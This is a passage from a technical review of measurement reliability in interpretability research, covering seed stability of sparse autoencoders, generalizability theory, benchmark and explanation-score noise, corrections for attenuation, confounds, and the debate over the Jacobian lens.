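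Performance on other tests was mixed. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and accuracy when classifying text with a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. But scores fell slightly on two tests of whether removing chosen features has the intended effect, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Some features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction. Pooling makes the final dictionary more consistent, but the individual training runs still differ from each other as much as before.

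#### Training on differences between texts

A dictionary method is identifiable if enough data guarantees that it recovers the true features, apart from their order and scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for autoencoders trained on the differences between paired texts. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts differ within a pair, but the combination of concepts that differ must vary across pairs.

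The proof also assumes that activations encode concepts linearly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the number of varying concepts is no larger than the number of activation dimensions. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 4,096 varying concepts, while ordinary sparse dictionaries can have millions of features. The method is therefore more promising for a limited set of concepts than for listing everything a model represents.

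### Is there one list of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that there is probably no unique list of features for a dictionary to find. They describe the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, which researchers could divide up in other ways. On this view, disagreement between seeds is expected. The subspace results support this view, since a plane has no preferred pair of axes unless something about the data singles one out. The persistence of the disagreement with larger dictionaries and longer training also supports it.

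Song and colleagues argue that current training often fails to find a list of features that does exist. Their TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average matched cosine of about 0.80, and agreement was still rising for some types of dictionary when training ended. This result is compatible with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, which is the share of features above a threshold rather than an average cosine. The 0.80 is also a best case because of how Song and colleagues chose their settings.

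They support their view with a theorem. If every activation is an exact combination of at most k features, and no activation can arise from two different combinations, then a sufficiently varied dataset determines the features up to order and scale. For F features, the theorem uses a dataset of

k × (F choose k)²

examples. With 16,384 features and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for a real dictionary. Far fewer examples can be enough, however. The formula gives 940,800 for the experiment with 16 features and k = 3, but 50,000 sufficed for an average cosine of 0.97.

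The disagreement is mostly about whether real activations meet the theorem's first condition. Ordinary dictionaries leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so nobody has found the exact combinations the theorem requires. If they exist, better training should make the remaining features agree across seeds without worsening reconstruction. If some concepts occupy whole subspaces, their individual directions will keep changing with the seed.

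Each view is probably right about part of the dictionary. About half the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment reappear almost every time, and they account for most of the reconstruction. When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although many features still received convincing explanations. The stable features therefore seem to reflect something the model has learned. For the unstable features, comparing subspaces is currently better than comparing individual directions. A researcher who finds an important feature in one run should look for it in several others before treating it as a unit of the model's computation.

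## Separating the effects of data, seed, corpus and evaluation noise

Two dictionaries trained on different halves of a corpus may disagree because of the text, the random seed or both. Comparing them by a benchmark score adds evaluation noise. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be more text, more training runs, other corpora or more evaluation runs. A researcher can't tell which is needed from a single agreement figure.

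Psychologists had the same problem, because classical test theory combines all kinds of error in one term. From 1963, Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which separates the error by source. The theory treats a score as one of many equally acceptable scores that could have come from another test form, tester or occasion (Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*). Each of these sources of variation is called a facet. The universe score, which is the average over all acceptable conditions, replaces the true score of classical test theory.

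### Dividing the error among its sources

Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) worked out the theory for two facets in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*. Shavelson and Webb give an example with interviewers and raters. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Another 1.82 came from interviewers getting different information from different survivors, 0.27 from raters disagreeing about particular survivors, and 1.58 from everything else. Averaging over I interviewers and R raters shrinks the errors, so the reliability for comparing survivors is

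1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82/I + 0.27/R + 1.58/(I × R))

With one interviewer and one rater, this is 0.33, and with two of each it is 0.56. One interviewer and ten raters would give 0.48, the same as two interviewers and one rater. With one interviewer, no number of raters could raise it above 0.50.

These figures leave out differences that affect every survivor equally, such as one rater being stricter than the other, because such differences don't change the ranking. They do matter to anyone comparing a score with a fixed cut-off. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, calls the error in a ranking "relative error" and the larger error that includes these shifts "absolute error".

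For a fitted artifact, the simplest version is

expected squared error = T/n + V(seed) + V(corpus)

where T is the variance of a single example, as before, and the error is the distance from the average over all samples, seeds and acceptable corpora. Only T/n falls with more data from the same source. For mean-difference vectors and Jacobian lenses, the middle term is zero.

Whether a lens needs a corpus term depends on what the researcher claims. *Beyond classical metrics*, which applies the theory to physiological recordings, points out that reliability is always relative to a stated set of conditions. The term is necessary if the lens is supposed to show what a model represents in any language, but not if it is only meant for English web text. The disagreement between English and Chinese fits suggests that this term can be large.

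To estimate V(corpus), the researcher fits the artifact on two disjoint, equal-sized samples from each of several corpora. The squared difference averages 2T/n + 2V(corpus) between fits from different corpora and 2T/n between fits from the same corpus. Half the gap between these averages is V(corpus). But researchers rarely pick corpora at random, so the estimate depends heavily on which ones they include.

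### Two halves and two seeds

A crossed design combines every condition of one facet with every condition of another. For data and seeds, the smallest version has four fits: half A with seeds 1 and 2, and half B with the same two seeds. They allow three kinds of comparison:

| Comparison | Pairs of fits | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | A1–A2, B1–B2 | 2V(seed) |
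| New data, same seed | A1–B1, A2–B2 | between 2V(data) and 2V(data) + 2V(seed) |
| Both new | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 2V(data) + 2V(seed) |

V(data) is T/n for one half. The middle row is a range because the same seed may affect different data differently. If the seed shifts both fits equally, the shift cancels in their difference. If a small change in the text leads training to a different solution, using the same seed removes little or none of the seed variance. The safest estimates therefore use the other two rows. V(seed) is half the squared difference for the same data, and V(data) is half the increase in that squared difference when the data also changes.

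The numbers below are invented and use units where the target has length 1. In one case the data causes most of the disagreement, and in the other the seed does.

| | Data dominates | Seed dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| New data, same seed | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Both new | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| V(data) for one half | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| V(seed) | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Relative error, all the data | 32% | 41% |
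| Relative error, twice the data | 24% | 41% |
| Relative error, all the data, average of four seeds | 29% | 22% |

A researcher who trained each half once, with its own seed, would see only the "both new" figure, a cosine of about 0.85 between the halves in both cases. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects this to 0.92, but two full-sized fits would have a cosine of 0.91 in one case and 0.85 in the other. The formula gives the same estimate for both because it assumes that all the error shrinks with more data.

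Doubling the data is worthwhile in the first case but barely helps in the second, where averaging over seeds helps much more. For sparse dictionaries, averaging makes sense only if the matched features are noisy versions of the same direction. The three comparisons are useful even without averaging. For example, if 60% of features match when only the seed changes and 58% match when the text changes too, more text is unlikely to help much.

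Studies that hold the data fixed, including the seed studies of sparse dictionaries above, make only the first comparison, which measures seed variance alone. Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show how much a dictionary depends on its training text.

Cronbach and colleagues recommended crossed designs in most cases because they allow every component to be estimated. But Shavelson and Webb call these estimates the theory's "Achilles heel" because they are unstable at the usual sample sizes and can even be negative. For instance, if the "both new" difference is smaller than the same-data difference, V(data) is negative, and the usual fix is to treat it as zero. Using several random splits and more than two seeds makes negative estimates less likely.

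### Noise in benchmark scores

Evaluation scores are measurements too, and they can change when a researcher reruns the evaluation on the same artifact. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. The audit covered six evaluations:

- Sparse probing tests how well a probe can classify text from only a few of the dictionary's features, using five datasets.
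- The sae-probes version does the same with 113 datasets and a better-tuned penalty.
- Autointerp tests whether a language model can predict where a feature activates from a written explanation of it.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some features alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and leaves other facts alone.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for other classes still work.
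- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, for example where every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features linked to gender are removed.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so all the variation in scores is evaluation noise. The last column gives the smallest difference between two dictionaries, each scored once, that would be significant at the 95% level.

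| Evaluation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, one dictionary would have to score nearly twice as high as another for us to tell them apart from a single run of each.

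The smallest reliable difference between two scores is 3.93 times the standard deviation s. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of s√2, and the remaining factor of 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs. Averaging several runs of each dictionary lowers the threshold. Chanin gives thresholds of 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but the formula in the same appendix gives about 2.3s and 1.5s, so the higher figures are safer.

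A score can have low noise and still measure quality poorly, so Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations with known features. The measure of quality was the average cosine between the true features and their one-to-one matches in the dictionary. For concepts that the dictionaries had room to represent, sparse probing with 16 features had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with quality, depending on the type of concept. TPP with 10 features removed had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, where better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even at the usual setting of 10, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

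The third check tracked dictionaries during training on Gemma-2-2b. With 500 features removed, TPP and SCR scores fell as training continued, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin recommends against using either benchmark. The sae-probes benchmark did best, although it depends only on when features activate. Shuffling a real dictionary's decoder directions, which ruins its reconstructions, left its score at 0.881.

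#### Comparing similar dictionaries

Chanin also asked whether the benchmarks could separate four versions of one architecture that differed in a single setting. Training each version with three seeds and scoring it at several points in training made it possible to divide the variance of each score:

| Score | Version | Training seed | Point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 27% | 8% | 65% |
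| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 5% | 71% | 24% |

The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. In simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. For sparse probing with one feature, a researcher who trained each version once would mostly be measuring differences between seeds.

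A small share doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmark is poor, because the four versions may be almost equally good. Some of the variation over training is also real improvement rather than noise. For nine scores, the best version was different with each of the three seeds, which is fewer than the about 13 cases expected if the best version were chosen at random.

### Noise in explanation scores

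Autointerp scores depend on a longer series of choices. A researcher picks a corpus, draws texts that activate a feature, prompts one language model to explain the feature, and prompts another to apply the explanation to test texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied these choices for roughly 250 features at a time in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

The evaluation used four scores. Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Detection measures how well the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature, and fuzzing measures how well it picks out the marked tokens within a text that do so. Purity measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly are the ones that express the described concept.

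The table shows Pythia's intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and around 0 if the scores don't differ consistently between features.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Model that writes it | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
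| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of activating texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |

Low values for the corpus are partly legitimate, since a feature may really be easier to explain in one kind of text than in another. That explanation doesn't apply to a new draw from the same corpus. Yet for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw and the ten best in another had about as many features in common as two random lists would, which is less than one on average.

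The explanations hardly changed. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the noise to the test texts. Comparing the explanations alone would not have revealed this noise.

The experiments also compared these choices with the effect of dictionary architecture. On Pythia, architecture accounted for at most 2% of the variance in any score. On Apertus, it accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores and at most 3% in the others. The draw alone accounted for about half the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores on both models. These shares are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices.

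They also describe the scores of single features, whereas someone comparing architectures usually averages over many features. Noise that affects each feature separately mostly cancels in that average. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, even though individual scores were unreliable. This explains why Chanin found a standard deviation of only 0.004 for autointerp scores averaged over 1,000 features.

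Simulation's average over all the features, by contrast, ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although independent noise in about 240 features would move it by only about 0.02. Something about each draw must have shifted most features together. More draws will remove a shift of this kind, but more features won't. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar limit for benchmarks that a language model scores, where part of the noise remains no matter how many test items a researcher adds.

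Variance studies also miss any flaw that is present in every condition, because such a flaw adds no variance. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a rule based only on how the test items are built, not on the explanations, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the explanations. Repeating the evaluation would not expose this shortcut, because it is available in every run.

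### When to stop collecting data

A small pilot can provide all the variances needed to plan a larger study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends varying the factors that will vary in real use, estimating their variances, and projecting the error of larger designs. It also warns that the answer depends on which prompts and judges the pilot includes, so the projection is a guide and not a mechanical rule. For a fitted artifact, the procedure could be:

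1. Choose the readout that matters, such as a lens's top token or a probe's labels, and set a tolerance: the smallest change in it that would affect the conclusion.
2. Choose the resampling unit, set aside test data, and split the remaining units at random.
3. Fit the artifact on both halves at several sizes, such as an eighth, a quarter and half of all the data, and compare the readouts.
4. Plot the disagreement against sample size on logarithmic axes, and check whether the slope is near −1/2, as it should be if only sampling error remains.
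5. If training is random, repeat the fits with at least three seeds and estimate V(data) and V(seed).
6. Rerun the evaluation on one fixed artifact to measure its noise.
7. Predict how much the readout would improve with twice the data. Stop if the gain is below the tolerance or too small for the evaluation to detect.

For example, suppose two lenses, each fitted on 500 prompts, disagree on the top token for 6% of activations. A top token changes only when the gap between the leading scores is smaller than the error, so the disagreement rate falls roughly as 1/√n. Two lenses fitted on all 1,000 prompts would disagree on about 4.2%, and two fitted on 2,000 would disagree on about 3.0%. If a change of two percentage points would not affect the conclusion, another 1,000 prompts are not worth collecting.

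A researcher can stop adding data before reaching the desired accuracy. When only sampling error remains, unlimited data would bring 3.4 times the gain of the next doubling, so a researcher who needs disagreement below 1% should continue. If seed variance keeps the error too high, more seeds or a different training method are needed. If evaluation noise hides the gain, rerunning the evaluation often takes less compute than refitting the artifact. With sae-probes, the smallest reliable difference between single runs of two dictionaries is 0.008, so one run of each could not confirm an improvement of 0.003.

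Readers can check the decision if the paper reports:

- the corpus, the number of resampling units and the number of tokens
- what stayed together in the split, and how many splits the researcher averaged
- the agreement before and after correction, with the baseline for unrelated fits
- the agreement at each sample size and the fitted slope
- the number of seeds, and whether the data and its order changed with them
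- the readout, its tolerance and the predicted gain from doubling the data
- the number of evaluation runs and their standard deviation
- for explanation scores, the corpus, the number of draws, how the researcher selected the texts, and the versions of the models that explain and score

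## Why a stable artifact can still be wrong

Even if more data would not change an artifact, its label may be wrong. For example, a researcher might call a fitted direction "sentiment" when it measures something else. Whether the label is right is a question of validity, and psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity because a measurement can pass one test and fail another.

The direction has predictive validity if its scores correlate with an outcome that was not used to fit it, such as readers' ratings of new messages. Psychologists call that outcome the criterion.

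Construct validity is the degree to which the scores reflect sentiment itself rather than something that accompanies it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that no single criterion captures adequately, so the evidence has to come from many predictions. The scores should agree with other measures of sentiment (convergent evidence) and not vary with message length or politeness (discriminant evidence).

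A direction is causally valid if the model uses it in its computation. Changing activations along such a direction should change the output predictably. A probe can predict well without finding one, because activations may contain information that no later layer uses.

*Case Study*, a web page that applies such tests to sparse autoencoder features, rates the evidence for typical features as weak throughout. Researchers often label a feature from the texts that activate it most and then cite the same texts as confirmation. They rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm or fiction. Steering experiments often push a feature to five or ten times its usual activation, where the effects may not reflect normal computation. Lenses have a related problem because a single word can be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that if a lens shows only "photo", we can't tell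 whether the model represents photoperiodism or something else.

*Case Study* also argues that a result can't be valid if a second run does not reproduce it. For correlations, the limit is less strict, and we can derive it.

### How noise limits a correlation

Let X = T + E be the artifact's score for each text and Y = U + F the criterion, where E and F are errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). They do add to the variances. If R_X and R_Y are the two reliabilities, var(X) = var(T)/R_X and var(Y) = var(U)/R_Y. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations gives

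corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) × √(R_X × R_Y)

The correlation between the true scores can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed √(R_X × R_Y). If the direction's scores have a reliability of 0.9 and the readers' ratings 0.6, the ceiling is 0.73. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.68. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling is Spearman's correction for attenuation, from 1904.

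If the criterion has no measurement error, the ceiling on the correlation is √R_X, which is also the formula for the cosine between a full fit and its population target. A reliability of only 0.25 therefore allows a correlation as high as 0.5.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used the ceiling to interpret a correlation of zero. They put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and measured how each model's accuracy changed on each question. Overall accuracy often barely moved, but some questions became much harder and others easier. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between different models' changes was 0.00. Either the models are sensitive to different questions, or the measured changes were mostly noise.

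To test whether noise could explain the zero correlation between models, Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 40 answers behind each measured change into two halves. The changes from the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87, depending on the model, and at 0.75 or more after the Spearman-Brown correction. The highest correlation that could be observed between any two models is therefore at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as at least 0.22, so noise alone can't explain the zero.

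The paper describes the reliabilities on the other benchmarks as comparable, but some are much lower. On GPQA, which had 190 questions, two of the eight models had split-half correlations of 0.22 and 0.32. Reliabilities this low limit the expected observed correlation between the two models to 0.42, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.13, which is hard to tell from zero with so few questions.

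#### When the correction fails

Correcting a correlation by dividing it by a ceiling depends most on the errors being independent. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts how much the pseudo-words change its accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.66 when they computed both quantities from the same answers, but 0.21 when they used separate answers for each. Much of the 0.66 correlation came from shared errors, and the correction would have inflated it further.

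The reliabilities must also be based on the same amount of data as the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* tests whether an attention head's alignment, a measure of how closely its output points along its own value vector, predicts how much removing the aligned part changes the model's loss. For Pythia-160M, the paper divides a correlation of 0.149, based on the whole corpus, by a ceiling of 0.645, based on half of it, and gets 0.23. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula first, to estimate reliability for the whole corpus, raises the ceiling to about 0.77 and lowers the result to 0.19. The paper presents the 0.23 only as a diagnostic.

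The same experiment shows that a measure can be reliable without having predictive validity. The alignment measure had a split-half reliability above 0.99 in all three models. Its correlation with the effect of removal was 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M, although the half-corpus ceiling for Pythia-410M was 0.73.

Dividing by an estimated reliability is also risky when the estimate may be near zero. Within each of 100 image classes, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two scores for how hard an image is to learn. After the standard correction, the correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error of the correction is infinite under mild conditions, even if the reliabilities come from separate training runs. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities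 are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Applied to all 50,000 images together, this method raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. In small samples, comparing the observed correlation with the ceiling, as Zhang and colleagues do, is usually safer than dividing by the ceiling.

### A confound that survives every split

A high ceiling does not mean that the artifact comes close to it. Let w be the direction the researcher wants, and let q be a confound, such as message length, that differs between the two members of every contrast pair. The population target is then w + q. If w and q are perpendicular and both have length 1, the target has length √2, and its cosine with the wanted direction is

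w·(w + q)/√2 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

Both halves of the data contain q, so splitting can't reveal it. The table adds the cosine with w to the earlier example, in which the halves of 500 contrast pairs agree at 0.80.

| Contrast pairs | Cosine between halves | Full fit with target | Full fit with wanted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 6,250 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.70 |
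| 25,000 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.71 |

Using fifty times as much data raises the agreement from 0.80 to almost 1 but only reduces the angle to the wanted direction from 48 to 45 degrees. The cosine with w would approach 0.89 if the confound had half the norm of w, and 0.45 if it had twice the norm. Testing the direction on new pairs from the same source would not expose the problem, because length separates those pairs too.

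A second dataset with a different confound does expose the problem. If the new confound q′ has length 1 and is perpendicular to w and q, the two population targets, w + q and w + q′, have a cosine of 0.5. The square root of this, 0.71, is the cosine of each target with w. The algebra is the same as for split-half reliability, with datasets in place of prompts and confounds in place of sampling errors. Averaging the two fits raises the cosine with w to 0.82, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. But comparing or averaging datasets helps only with confounds they do not share. If the pleased messages are longer in both datasets, the length component remains.

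### Systematic error in the Jacobian lens

A lens can have systematic error even with a perfectly chosen corpus. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the least-squares matrix for predicting final-layer activations from intermediate ones. It shows that the two are equal if the intermediate activations are normally distributed.

A function's average derivative can differ from its least-squares slope, depending on how the input is distributed. Let f(h) = h³. If h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, both are 3. If h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1, but the least-squares slope is 0.6. More samples would make both estimates more precise, but the difference would remain. Even the best-fitting line would have some error, because f is not linear.

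On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors are largest in early layers and shrink towards the output. They suggest this is why the lens gives poor readouts early in the network. However, the gap between the two matrices counts as an error only if the goal is to predict the final activations. Gurnee and colleagues have a different goal, and most of the dispute about the lens comes from that difference.

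### The dispute over GPT-2

The failed replication on GPT-2 small compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 60 held-out prompts, using the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43 across all layers. A coding error is unlikely to be the cause, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced the fitted one, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the activations.

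Refitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 should remove 55% of the sampling error, but the ranks hardly changed, so too little data does not explain the result. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence made far more difference. In the early layers, the typical rank improved from 8,320 with all positions to 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32. The choice of positions changes what the lens would converge to with unlimited data, so most of the shortfall was systematic error by this criterion. Even with 32 positions left out, the lens lost the comparison at every layer.

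The Jacobian lens did come out ahead in one variant, at 7 of the 11 layers, when only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries were kept. But on every prompt, this variant's top token was one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well on ranks even when its output doesn't depend on the input, which means the criterion needs checking as well as the lens.

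On GPT-2 medium, the replication put the Jacobian lens ahead at only one of 23 layers, where the two lenses' ranks differed by 1. The engineering analysis of that model, described earlier, traced the weakness to a few directions that the matrix amplifies about ten times as much as the rest. This amplification favours grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding λ times the identity to the matrix improved the predictions at every layer.

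That repair is weaker evidence for the lens than it seems. As λ grows, the λh term dominates (J + λI)h, and normalisation removes the factor λ, so the repaired lens approaches the logit lens. Because the logit lens is the better predictor, moving towards it improves the predictions whatever J contains. Only the repaired lens's narrow advantage over the logit lens at layer 12 suggests that J contributes something, and that result needs confirmation on prompts that were not used to choose λ.

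#### Anthropic's criterion

Anthropic's paper had already reported that the Jacobian lens has the same weakness on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they want the lens to show concepts the model computes on the way to its answer, and a lens that anticipates the answer can hide them.

On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens every time, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two sets where the lenses are applied at a full stop or a line break. It is trained to predict the next token, and at those positions the next token reveals little about the concept.

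Their causal test swaps one concept for another. The model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The researchers measured how strongly the activation points along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the other two lenses worked substantially less often.

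Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't already contain some of "8", because if it did, both swaps should work at the same layers.

Another result is less convincing. On the two-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting either of the others, but the lens defines its directions by their effect on the output, so a larger effect is partly built in. That built-in effect can't explain why a swap produces one particular new answer. The recovery score counts the known concepts that the lens misses but not the false ones that it lists, and anyone using the lens as a monitor would need both counts.

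#### Weighing the two sides

In the GPT-2 models tested, the averaged derivatives did not make the logit lens a better predictor. One result also fits poorly with Anthropic's account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though it averages effects on all later positions and so might be expected to do well on tokens further ahead.

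Neither GPT-2 test looked for known intermediate concepts, though, and models this small may compute few of them. Gurnee and colleagues used Claude models in all the experiments described here, and they say they don't know whether smaller models have the same structure. The lens can therefore have causal validity in Claude and poor predictive validity in GPT-2 without contradiction. The concept-swap test still needs to be run on GPT-2, with two-step questions that the model can answer.

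Models in between provide some evidence. The successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, mentioned earlier, comes from a commentary by Neel Nanda that Anthropic published. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Minerva-7B. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens lists competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, where the logit lens shows nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two lenses give nearly identical results. Intervening along the Jacobian lens's direction for a target token corrected 11 answers, while intervening with a random direction, an unrelated token or the true token corrected none. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to the target token, but it rests on 25 prompts, 18 of which use the same kind of framing.

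### Features from random models

Sparse dictionaries need a different control, because a convincing feature may come from the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain the features. The explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models.

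A network with random weights still gives different activations for different words, and words in real text follow strong patterns, so a feature can respond to one word or to a few that often appear together. Such a feature is easy to explain. A good explanation score is therefore not evidence that training the network produced the feature.

The control gives the score that a feature can reach without any learning, so a claim about what the model has learned needs evidence beyond this baseline. It does not show that features from trained models are meaningless. Reproducibility across seeds was more informative in the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where the share of stable features collapsed when the weights were random.

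A steering vector can be stable across splits even when it comes from a random network. The network's activations are a fixed function of the text, so the mean difference between pleased and annoyed messages has a well-defined population value, and with enough pairs the two halves will agree almost perfectly. Shuffling the labels would not detect this either, because the real labels do correspond to different words. Only the random-model control, which compares the trained model with a random one, shows how much of the direction depends on training.

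### When fits differ but work equally well

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an artifact because its parameters change between fits. Li and Ni trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, with different seeds and compared its internal features one coordinate at a time. The reliability of a coordinate across seeds was 0.003, which looks like noise. They then used half of the test images to find the rotation that best aligned the runs, and measured again on the other half. The reliability rose to 0.813, because the networks had learned much the same features in different coordinate systems.

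For a related reason, two probes can have different weights but similar scores. Changing a probe's weights along directions where the activations barely vary hardly affects its output. Two probes whose weights have a cosine of 0.1 might give scores that correlate at 0.95 across texts. The R_X in the attenuation formula is the reliability of the scores, not the weights, so each probe could then correlate with an error-free criterion at no more than about 0.97.

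Researchers should therefore check that the labels are stable if they want to monitor a model, and that the direction is stable if they claim to have found the one the model uses. An average over many inputs can also hide differences that matter. In Braun's experiments, steering vectors from different prompt formats worked about equally well overall but changed different answers. A feature that appears in only one training run may still describe something real.

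#### Reporting prediction and reproducibility together

Brain-imaging researchers have long reported both prediction accuracy and reproducibility. Strother, Anderson and colleagues (2002) introduced a framework for measuring them in *The Quantitative Evaluation of Functional Neuroimaging Experiments*. They divide a study's participants into two halves and fit a model to each half to predict the task from a brain scan. They measure prediction accuracy by testing each model on the other half, and reproducibility, r, by correlating the two models' brain maps. They repeat this over many splits and plot one measure against the other.

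The two maps also yield a signal-to-noise ratio. If both are scaled to a variance of 1, their sum has variance 2(1 + r) and their difference has variance 2(1 − r). The difference contains only noise. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the average of the two maps is 2r/(1 − r), or 2 when r is 0.5. This is equivalent to the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the signal's share of the variance, two thirds in this example.

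Reproducibility and predictive accuracy need to be checked together. A method that ignores the data and always returns the same map is perfectly reproducible but predicts at chance, while a very flexible method may predict well with a map that changes from sample to sample. For a probe, the researcher can plot both measures for several strengths of the weight penalty and see where extra stability begins to reduce accuracy. The regression methods that Tian and Zalesky compared differed far more in the stability of their weights than in accuracy, so there was little reason to interpret the least stable weights. Both measures can still be high when the map reflects a confound that is present in all the data.

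### Stability in clustering

A similar problem arises in clustering, where researchers often choose the number of clusters by checking which choice gives the most stable result. *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) analyses this practice for methods that minimise an objective, such as k-means, which places K centres to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centre. It proves that, with enough data, the result is stable if the objective has a single best solution and unstable if it has several, regardless of whether K is the right number of clusters.

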